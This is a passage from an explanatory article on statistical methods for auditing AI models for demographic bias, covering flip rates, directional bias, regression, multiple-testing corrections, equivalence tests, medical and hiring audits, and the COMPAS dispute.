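| ministral-3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| llama3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The first two columns are comparable because the seed differs in both. The figure for gemma3 is lower in the last column than in the first because the seed is shared, not because changing a patient's race or sex makes the model more consistent.

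For gemma3, the excess over rerun disagreement is 1.4 points. If real, it would correspond to a typical shift of about 12 points in the probability of a strong opioid, since 0.12 squared is about 0.014. With only six cases, it could also be chance. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference, but they could not exclude effects of around 20 points on opioid decisions.

They then tested 24 configurations of 17 models, most of them also on 50 cases written by a clinician. The label-change rate exceeded rerun disagreement by a median of half a point and by at most 4.2 points. Sharing a seed helped much less than in the first experiment. The median flip rate with a shared seed was 0.89 times the rate with different seeds, and 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit. Those 11 included every seeded configuration with reasoning on or set to high effort, as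 one would expect if long texts soon diverge. The service the researchers used to access Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept a seed.

### Changing words that should not matter

To find out whether a model responds to the group or merely to a change in the text, an auditor needs a comparison in which the text changes but the group does not. Reruns and shared seeds cannot separate these two explanations. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice, and tested 11 models at temperatures of 0.1 or below. In some pairs, they changed the person's name or stated race. In others, they changed the framing of a fact or the prestige of a source, such as a top bank's analyst instead of an investor's blog.

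As a baseline, the researchers used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the decisions changed. The average flip rate was 2.2% for demographic changes, 5.8% for prestige changes and 5.0% for framing changes. Demographic flip rates were below 5% in all ten fields, which the researchers took to imply that safeguards against demographic bias are "broadly effective".

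That reading doesn't follow from the identity, because there can be a real effect even when the flip rate is within the noise. The demographic rate is also less than half the baseline, even though an expected flip rate can't be lower than the average rerun disagreement of the same two versions. Either the low rate is due to chance, or the control pairs measured something besides rerun disagreement, such as sensitivity to the synonyms. Each model answered only about 100 demographic pairs in the main comparison, so a rate of 2% is about two changed decisions.

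Basu and Chakraborty also describe a stricter test, which makes 20 random word swaps in each case, in the same part of the text as the name. A case counts as a "win" if the name change flips the decision and the random swaps flip it less often on average. A win rate above 55% is supposed to confirm that the model responds to the name in particular. The paper gives no win rates, but none could have reached 55%, because a case can only be a win if its decision flipped, and the highest flip rate in any field was 22.6%. A better test would compare the average flip rate for name changes with the average for random swaps.

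An irrelevant personal detail is a more realistic control than a random word. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank four applicants with identical qualifications. The models ranked all four equal every time, both when the applicants differed only in names that signalled different races and when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore show only that the models treat identically qualified applicants alike when they appear side by side, though the result for names alone might have looked like evidence of care about race.

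When the researchers asked the models what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time for both kinds of comparison. The researchers therefore took their ranking results from applicants whose qualifications differed, with names balanced across strong and weak applications. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons, across rankings, ratings and yes/no decisions, was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the rankings, being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference the study measured.

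### Reversing the order of the answers

A model that prefers whichever option comes first can appear to prefer a group. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested this in models that choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The researchers swapped the order of the answers but did not change the group label, so their flip rates measure sensitivity to presentation.

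One question describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, and asks which group uses drugs. The description gives no evidence either way, so the correct choice is "Can't answer". The model Laya chose "poor people" with probability 0.83 when that answer was listed first, and "rich people" with probability 0.84 when that was first. An auditor who used only one order would have found a bias against whichever group was listed first.

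The study covers 1,638,000 decisions by twelve models and one variant. Swapping the positions of two answers changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model and the type of question. To check for ordinary variation, the researchers repeated the test on ten of the configurations with the questions asked in a different sequence, which changed 0.52% of the choices. Most of these models ran at temperature 0, so that figure mainly reflects how the computer grouped the questions, not random sampling. Rerunning the test changed very few choices even in models whose answers depended heavily on position. The researchers recommend running every question with its answers in more than one order.

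The last part of their protocol is to read the "mass", the probability the model gives to each answer, as well as its choice. A commercial model called Jev declined to pick a group on 99.5% of the questions that had no right answer, so a count of its choices shows almost no bias. But when asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to declining, 0.36 to the judge and none to the cook. If a model reports these probabilities, an auditor can compare p₁ and p₂ without estimating them from repeated runs.

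### Typing errors that create bias

Changes that should not matter may also push decisions in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied models that judge whether a passage is biased. Each passage answers a question that invites a stereotype about two named people. For example, one of two employees was exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The model decides whether the passage picks one of the people or stays neutral.

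The researchers took 3,822 such passages and added five kinds of surface error, including typing mistakes, informal spelling and missing punctuation. With typing mistakes in about 30% of the words, the judges changed their decisions as follows:

| Judge | From neutral to biased | From biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

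For every judge except GPT-5.4, the difference between the two columns is too large to be due to chance. Llama had called 55% of the clean passages neutral, so it had similar numbers of decisions to change in each direction. The three open models always picked the most likely token, so a rerun control would have shown little or no noise to compare with these changes. The researchers suggest that a judge must take in the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict but can pick a side from a few surviving fragments.

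When passages contained several kinds of error, the four judges saw bias in 102 passages about religion and 101 about disability, but only 39 about gender, that they had earlier judged unbiased. An auditor who used such judges on careless, informal text could therefore overestimate bias by different amounts for different groups. However, the researchers counted a verdict as biased whenever the judge picked one of the two people, whether or not that choice matched the stereotype. They also designed the errors to preserve meaning, but did not have human readers check whether the meaning had changed.

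### Why a changed label is not a changed person

Suppose a woman's loan file shows a three-year gap in employment while she cared for a child. Changing "woman" to "man" leaves the gap in place. A model that penalises gaps would refuse both versions and have a flip rate of zero, even if the applicant would probably not have had the gap as a man.

Kusner and colleagues defined a decision as counterfactually fair in 2017 if it would be the same in a world where the person belonged to the other group. Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of the file. Changing only the label is a narrower test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues describe as a test of whether the decision depends on a piece of text. A null result puts an upper limit on how much the model could be responding to a stated label, but the model may still respond to names, postcodes or writing style.

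A new label can also introduce differences unrelated to the group. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names suggest social class as well as race, and that their design cannot separate the two. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, gemma3 seemed to rate the pain of White men slightly lower than everyone else's when names were the only cue. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names. On average, gemma3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than "Greg Baker's", but only 0.01 points higher than "Todd Walsh's". An audit with one name per group could have mistaken the effect of a single name for an effect of race or sex.

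The result can depend on which part of the label changes. In *EQUITRIAGE*, two models tended to give women less urgent ratings than men. Changing the gender word alone produced this difference in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Gemini 3 Flash it appeared only when the name and gender changed together.

Changing close stand-ins for the group label as well as the label itself brings the test closer to a causal counterfactual. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, resets every feature that the auditor lists as a protected attribute or a close stand-in for one, then scores the applicant again. This method needs only two queries per decision and no causal model, but it cannot detect the influence of stand-ins that the auditor leaves off the list. In a test on census records that treated high income as being hired, Barach reset sex, race and an indicator of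 being over 40. Correcting the decisions that changed narrowed the gap between the groups' selection rates but did not achieve legal parity, because the features that counted as merit, such as education and weekly hours, were correlated with the protected ones.

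## Directional bias between groups

A flip rate does not show which group gains from the changed decisions. To measure directional bias, the auditor subtracts the decision probability under one label from the probability under the other in each case, and then averages the differences:

directional bias = average of (p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ is the approval probability with a man's label and p₂ with a woman's, so a negative result means the model favours men.

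One run of each version is enough for an unbiased estimate of the label's effect. The auditor scores a case +1 if the model approves only the woman's version, −1 if it approves only the man's, and 0 if the decisions match. If the model approves the man's version with probability p₁ and the woman's with probability p₂, the expected score is p₂(1 − p₁) − p₁(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₂ − p₁. Disagreement between reruns makes the scores noisier but doesn't shift their average, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract a baseline. The expected score equals the label's effect, whereas the flip rate increases only by the square of that effect.

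### Why a gap between real groups is different

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of the men who apply and 50% of the women. The raw gap is 10 points, but the men and women submitted different files. The auditor now puts a man's label on the women's files, and their approval rate rises to 52%. That splits the gap in two:

raw gap (50 − 60) = effect of the label (50 − 52) + difference between the files (52 − 60)

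The label accounts for 2 points and the files account for 8. Those 8 points may still be unfair, as with the penalty for employment gaps, but they are not directional bias.

Both quantities have uses. US regulators judge hiring by raw selection rates, under a rule of thumb that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But a raw gap can arise even when the model doesn't respond to the group label. In the census records that Barach used, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes. A model that predicted income perfectly from facts other than sex would have a raw gap of almost 20 percentage points, even if changing the sex label never changed a decision.

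Differences between applications can also affect an audit designed to exclude them. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of hiring cases, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than the comparison group. The subset happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. Once both groups had the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

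### One hundred changed decisions

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 cases once under each label and 100 decisions change. The flip rate is 10% whichever way they change, but the directional bias depends on the split:

| Changes favouring women / men | Flip rate | Directional bias | 95% interval | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 10% | 0 points | −2 to +2 | 1.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 10% | +2 points | 0 to +4 | 0.057 |
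| 80 / 20 | 10% | +6 points | +4 to +8 | about 0.000000001 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no decisions, ignores the 900 cases in which nothing changed. If the label has no effect, each of the other 100 decisions is equally likely to have changed in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

An 80/20 split is almost impossible by chance, but a 60/40 split is borderline. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05, while a 61/39 split would meet it with a p-value of 0.035. A finding of bias should not depend on one applicant's decision. The interval is more informative because it shows that the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a 4-point advantage for women.

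### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose labeling an applicant as a woman raises the approval probability by 10 percentage points on 500 personal loans and lowers it by 10 percentage points on 500 business loans. The directional bias is zero, even though the label affects every applicant. Testing more cases in the same mix would not reveal the problem, because the true average effect is zero.

An auditor can detect shifts that cancel out across cases in two ways. The first is to estimate the bias separately for types of case chosen in advance, here personal and business loans. The second is to subtract rerun disagreement from the flip rate. The difference equals the average squared shift, which is the squared bias plus the variance of the shift across cases. Here the difference is 1 percentage point and the bias is zero, so the shifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

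*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on questions about two people, with enough context to identify the correct answer. When the people differed in race and social class, the models were more accurate if the correct answer matched a stereotype. When they differed in race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate if the correct answer contradicted a stereotype. Pooling the two sets of questions would have partly hidden both effects because they run in opposite directions.

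Opposite biases can also cancel when an audit groups patients under a broad label. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 invented cases of acute pain, half of them due to cancer. In the non-cancer cases, the models recommended opioids for about 38% of patients with no stated identity, 41% of those described as unhoused and 36% of those described as low-income. An audit that combined the last two groups into a single category for "poor" patients could have found almost no difference from patients with no stated identity.

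### A separate intercept for every case

Simple subtraction becomes awkward when some answers are missing, or when the auditor varies several things at once, such as sex, race and the order of the options. Regression handles all of these together:

decision = intercept for the case + β × label + error

The label is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. Each case has its own intercept, called a fixed effect, which accounts for everything about the file that stays the same when the label changes, so only comparisons within a case determine β. If every case has the same number of runs under each label, β equals the average paired difference.

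The default formula for the margin of error wrongly treats repeated runs of one file as independent evidence. Clustered standard errors correct this by adding up the errors within each file before measuring how much the totals vary.

Sometimes the analysis has to cluster on something other than the case. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which examines how long a fairness audit of a commercial model stays valid, used 36 founders' names. Each name appeared at both levels of education but had only one gender and one origin, so the paper could compare education levels within a name but had to compare genders between names. The analysis therefore clusters on the 36 names. Thousands more calls with the same names would provide little evidence about how the model treats women with other names.

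With very few clusters, no result can be convincing. Young and Matthews used a sign-flip test in their pain audit. The test averages the differences within each case, then reverses the signs of those averages in every possible combination. It counts how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Six cases allow only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

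### The version for yes/no decisions

The regression above assumes that a label adds the same number of points to every probability, which can't hold for a case already at 99%. Logistic regression works with odds, p/(1 − p), instead:

log odds of approval = intercept for the case + β × label

The label multiplies the odds by e^β, the odds ratio. With one run per version, ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each case doubles the estimate of β, because each intercept is estimated from only two decisions. Conditional logistic regression avoids this problem by using only the cases whose decision changed. Its odds ratio is the number of changes in one direction divided by the number in the other. For the 60/40 split, the conditional method gives 1.5 and the ordinary method gives 2.25. For an 80/20 split, they give 4 and 16.

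Odds ratios are easy to misread even when the method is right. An odds ratio of 1.5 moves an approval probability from 50% to 60%, but from 95% only to 96.6%. Omar and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.73 for opioid recommendations to Black unhoused patients without cancer. The recommendation rate rose only from about 38% to 41%, far less than the 73% increase a reader might infer. Those two rates alone give an odds ratio of about 1.15, while the 1.73 comes from a model that accounts for differences between cases. The two odds ratios probably differ because most decisions were nearly certain whatever the label, so the label could change the decision in only a few cases.

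### More cases or more reruns

An auditor who can make 2,000 calls could run 1,000 cases once under each label, or 20 cases 50 times under each. The best choice depends on V, the variance of the label's true effect from case to case, and S, the variance of a single run, which is p(1 − p) averaged over cases and labels.

The average of R runs on one version has variance S/R. The difference between two such averages has variance 2S/R. A different sample of cases would also have had different effects, which adds V. Averaging over n independent cases divides the total by n:

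variance of the estimated bias = V/n + 2S/(nR)

The quantity 2S is the average rerun disagreement. The audit uses N = 2nR calls, and substituting N gives 2RV/N + 4S/N. For a fixed N, the second term is constant and the first grows with R, so the best estimate of average bias comes from one run per version and as many cases as possible.

The following figures assume a rerun disagreement of 16% and label effects with a standard deviation of 20 points between cases:

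| Cases | Runs per version | Standard error of average bias | Standard error for one case's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 40 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.9 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.6 points | 6 points |

The last column matters when an applicant complains. To establish that sex affected the decision on that applicant's file, the auditor has to run the file many times, since the other 999 files provide little evidence about it.

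Preparing cases can also cost money, for example if a doctor has to write each one, and this makes reruns better value. Let C be the cost of preparing a case and c the cost of running both versions once. The best number of runs per version is the square root of (C/c) × (2S/V). If a case costs $10 to write and a pair of runs costs 10 cents, the best number in the example is 20 runs per version. If the auditor can't get more than 100 cases, reruns lower the standard error from 4.5 points towards 2 points, but never below 2.

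The V/n term disappears if the auditor wants to know only about these particular cases. Young and Matthews analyze their first four models both with each pair of runs as the unit and with each case as the unit. The first analysis describes the six cases they wrote, while the second is the basis for claims about other patients.

### Many comparisons at once

An audit of several models, groups and outcomes soon involves hundreds of tests. Even if no label has an effect, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Auditors correct for this in several ways.

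The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, made 18 planned comparisons within each model and so required a p-value below about 0.0028. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

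The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the tests with the k smallest p-values as findings. If five tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, Bonferroni gives one finding, Holm gives two and Benjamini–Hochberg gives four.

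The result also depends on which tests the auditor counts together. A p-value of 0.005 passes Holm's correction as the smallest of seven but fails as the smallest of 36. An auditor who groups the tests after seeing the results can pick the grouping that gives a preferred conclusion, so auditors should fix the grouping in advance or disclose any change. *Auditing a Moving Target* discloses that one of its groupings changed after the data were collected.

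### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

In 2024 researchers tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real pain cases and found no significant effect of race or sex on opioid recommendations. The hospital group Mass General Brigham restated this as a finding that the models "demonstrated no differences" in its press release, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. Young and Matthews point out that the size of difference the study could have detected is unknown.

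A non-significant result may mean that the effect is small or that the audit had too few cases to detect it. Suppose one auditor tests 1,000 cases and finds 100 changed decisions, 50 favouring each sex, while another tests 100 cases and finds 10 changed decisions, 5 favouring each sex. Both estimate a bias of zero. The 95% interval is ±2 points for the first and about ±6 for the second, so the second model could still favour one sex by 5 points.

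In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a larger difference in each direction. The auditor can declare equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the first audit passes because its 90% interval is ±1.6 points, and the second fails because its interval is ±5.2 points.

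A badly chosen margin can make the test meaningless. The 80/20 split above has a 90% interval of about 4.4 to 7.6 points, so it counts as "equivalent to zero" within a 10-point margin even though the bias is clear. Vohra and Ravikiran based their margin on an earlier study of charitable aid, which found that models ranked some minority applicants 0.067 positions lower. They tested whether their own data could exclude a penalty that large. In hiring, they could exclude it after adding 12,000 ranked places to the data. In lending and medical triage, the smallest penalties they could exclude were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible.

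They also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test whether their method would detect them. The method estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval that included zero.

### The pain-management audit

Clinicians have often given minority patients less treatment for pain. Young and Matthews designed their pain audit, whose flip rates appear above, to find out whether language models do the same. All 24 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, answered the researchers' own six cases, and 17 also answered the 50 clinician-written cases from a public set called Q-Pain.

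Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after controlling the false discovery rate across the whole study. If the tests had been independent and no label had any effect, about 69 would have been below 0.05. However, the comparisons share the White man's responses, and those based on six cases can barely reach 0.05, so the low count is not itself evidence of fairness.

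Six differences remained significant after Holm's correction, which was applied within each group of seven comparisons. In all six, a Black patient received a higher pain rating or was offered opioids more often than the White man. The rating differences were 0.15 to 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often. When the case stated race, Black patients' pain ratings were higher than White patients' in 15 of the 17 configurations, though typically by only 0.03 points.

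The equivalence tests support a stronger conclusion about pain ratings than about opioids. These are the results for the 238 comparisons of each outcome on the Q-Pain cases:

| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin | Margin needed to cover all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 (1 point) | 237 (0.25 points) | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) | 16.3 percentage points |
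| High dose | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) | 15.7 percentage points |

The one-point margin is half of the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. That is wide for a comparison between groups, but the ratings also pass with a margin of a quarter of a point. For opioids, the audit can't rule out differences that would matter to patients. Some of the apparent equivalence also comes from the cases, because nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another patient to receive one more often.

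The dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. The White man received the high dose in 6% of gemma3 12B's responses and 93% of llama3.2 3B's. The researchers preregistered neither study and wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results, so they describe the analysis as exploratory.

### Audits that found a bias

Omar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the same kind of decision. They described each patient in 34 ways and collected 3.4 million answers. The models recommended opioids significantly more often for several groups after correction for multiple testing, with the largest effects for unhoused patients. The researchers concluded that models reinforce existing biases in pain care.

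For race, the two audits barely conflict. In both, the differences that stood out were toward more opioids for Black patients. The shifts in the non-cancer cases were about 3 points, which an audit with 500 cases and ten models can detect but one with 50 cases usually can't. A 3-point shift also falls within the 10-point margin that Young and Matthews used, so an effect that was significant in one audit would have counted as equivalent to zero in the other, and both descriptions can be correct.

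The sign of the difference also means different things in these studies. In the pain audit, more opioids count as better treatment because doctors have historically undertreated Black patients. Omar and colleagues consider the same shift dangerous because the models also rated many of these patients as more likely to misuse drugs. The sign shows which way decisions differ between groups, so the auditor has to decide separately whom the difference harms.

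The choice of groups explains more of the disagreement, because Young and Matthews did not test housing status. In the non-cancer cases, the odds ratio was 1.61 for White unhoused patients and 1.73 for Black unhoused patients, so most of the effect was associated with housing status.

Omar and colleagues found almost identical pain scores for every group, but this is weak evidence of equal judgement because their cases stated the patient's own pain rating, which a model can repeat. In a pilot, Young and Matthews found that models given such a rating repeated it in 61% to 100% of responses, depending on the model, so they removed it from their main cases.

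Some effects found in other medical tasks are too large to be explained by the choice of statistical method. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an audit of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The direction can also vary with the model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested a lower need for pain medication in women. But the pain audit, which included several Qwen models, found no consistent difference between the sexes.

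Audits of the same trait can give conflicting results when the task changes. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten models. Two of the methods forced the model to choose between people of different ages. Models favoured the younger candidate in one and leaned against the stereotype in the other.

### Stated labels and names

An auditor can state a patient's race or imply it with a name. Young and Matthews ran the same cases both ways to test whether stating race suppresses a bias that an indirect cue would reveal, as some researchers suspect. Names did not reveal a hidden disadvantage. The typical Black–White difference in pain ratings was +0.02 points with names and +0.03 with labels, and all six differences that remained significant after Holm's correction came from labels. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which compared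 six kinds of cue, likewise found stronger bias with highly explicit cues than with implicit ones.

Models may show no bias in tests that use names because they often don't recognize a name as a sign of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the user's race from the same prompts used to test for bias. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a stated label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 99% and 5% to 11%. A null result with names therefore doesn't show whether the model ignored race or never inferred it. An auditor can check by asking the model to guess the user's race, although its guess doesn't directly show what influenced the decision.

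The main experiment used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, in which neither race nor sex should have affected the answer. The requests signalled race through labels, names, African American English or earlier conversations. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues on the direction of racial bias 32% of the time, and of sex bias 23% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a single cue is not enough to establish the direction of bias.

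Some of these reversals may have little to do with race. Dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of a request, and including an earlier conversation makes it longer. Tonneau and colleagues fitted regressions with a separate intercept for each prompt and found that reading difficulty predicted the answer in all nine combinations. One model, OLMo 2 7B, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its advice than in that of the other two models. Speakers of that dialect would receive different advice whether the model was responding to their race or to their grammar.

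Omar and colleagues found a bias in pain treatment, and Young and Matthews mostly did not. Both studies stated race outright, so the type of cue can't explain the difference. The number of cases and the choice of groups are better explanations. A direct test would be to run the larger set of 1,000 cases on the newer models, leaving out the patients' own pain ratings and including housing status among the labels.

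## Imbalanced inaccuracy: unequal errors between groups

A model can approve men and women at the same rate and still make more mistakes about women, as Model C does in the loan example. To detect this, an auditor compares every decision with its recorded outcome, calculates an error measure for each group, and subtracts one group's figure from the other's. Four measures are common:

| Error measure | Calculation for each group of borrowers |
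|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all loans |
| False positive rate | Bad loans approved ÷ all bad loans |
| False negative rate | Good loans refused ÷ all good loans |
| Mean absolute error | Total size of the errors, ignoring their direction ÷ all cases |

The first three suit yes/no decisions, and the last suits numbers such as prison terms. In lending, a false positive benefits the borrower, at least at first. In criminal justice, the "positive" decision is usually a warning that someone is dangerous, so a false positive harms that person.

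The denominators matter because some audits use the same names for different calculations. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a system for checking models that flag people for review, divides the number of false flags by the number of people in the group and calls the result a false positive rate. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in one group and 50 of the 100 in another do not merit a flag, and the model wrongly flags 5 in each. The usual false positive rates are 50% and 10%, but the paper's calculation gives 5% for both groups.

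Auditors also choose whether to compare groups' error rates by difference or by ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio instead of the more common difference. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the first is double the second. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate either measure.

### The same accuracy, or the same approvals

Suppose a lender tests a model on 100 loans from each of two groups, and 50 borrowers in each group repaid. The model approves 10 bad loans in the first group and refuses 10 good ones in the second:

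| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans approved / refused | 50 / 0 | 40 / 10 |
| Bad loans approved / refused | 10 / 40 | 0 / 50 |
| Total approvals | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 20% |

Accuracy is equal, but the first group gets 20 more loans. Now suppose the model makes 10 errors of each kind in the first group and none in the second:

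| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans approved / refused | 40 / 10 | 50 / 0 |
| Bad loans approved / refused | 10 / 40 | 0 / 50 |
| Total approvals | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 0% |

The model approves both groups equally, but all its mistakes are about the first group. Reporting the two error rates separately reveals the problem in both tables.

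Comparing accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the errors in the first table do 10 units of harm in one group and 30 in the other.

### Errors in the length of a sentence

Hu and colleagues use mean absolute error for prison terms, which ignores the direction of errors. In their example, a model gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real term is 150. Both groups have an error of 50 months, so the gap between them is zero.

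A model can also be less accurate for one group even when its average sentence is the same for both. Suppose two cases each have a recorded term of 150 months. The model gives 150 months in both when the defendant is labelled a man, but 100 months in one and 200 in the other when the defendant is labelled a woman. The average sentence is 150 months for each sex, but the mean absolute error is zero for men and 50 months for women.

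Hu and colleagues estimate the gap from real cases with the same kind of regression they use to test for directional bias, with a separate intercept for each case, but the outcome is the absolute error of the sentence instead of the sentence itself. The label's coefficient is then the difference in mean absolute error. Long sentences influence this figure most, because a 20% error is 2 months on a 10-month term and 30 months on a 150-month one. Using percentage errors would instead give short sentences too much influence, because 10 months instead of 2 is an error of 400%.

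### Groups of people and classes of answer

Some studies of "accuracy imbalance" compare a model's accuracy across possible answers rather than across groups of people. Lin (2026), in *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification*, examines a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. It classified 98% of the sports articles correctly, 97% of the business ones and 85% of the world news, but only 19% of the technology articles. Accuracy differed by an average of 42 percentage points between pairs of topics, which is a serious fault in a classifier.

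If a model's accuracy depends on which answer is correct, its accuracy can also differ between groups. Suppose a model approves 90% of good loans and refuses 50% of bad ones in every group. In a group where 80% of loans are good, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. In a group where 40% are good, it is 66%. The two groups have the same false positive and false negative rates, so the 16-point gap comes entirely from their different mix of good and bad loans.

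### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over unequal errors concerns COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to US courts for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. It uses answers to a questionnaire to score each defendant from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records. It treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these results:

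| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Precision is the share of people rated higher risk who did reoffend. ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated White defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants.

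Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. In the full reply, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that COMPAS had "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity". Predictive parity means equal precision, so a higher-risk rating is right about as often for Black defendants as for White ones. Accuracy equity means that the scores rank people equally well within each race. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. ProPublica itself calculated a similar measure and got 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for White ones.

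A score that ranks people well can still have unequal error rates between groups. If COMPAS added two points to every Black defendant's score (and the scale had room), the ranking among Black defendants would stay the same, but more of them would cross the cut-off and their false positive rate would rise. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, warns that AUC does not directly measure how often "high-risk" flags are correct. Accuracy equity and imbalanced inaccuracy are different quantities, although Hu and colleagues cite the first as an earlier name for the second.

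ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed on the counts but divided them by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. These 805 were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk. For White defendants, the same two shares were 23% and 41%. Black defendants fare worse by the first measure and White defendants slightly worse by the second. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica mistakenly described the 45% as a share of Black "higher risk" defendants.

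The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from a sentencer's point of view but biased from a defendant's. A judge who sees a rating wants to know how often it is right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high rating anyway.

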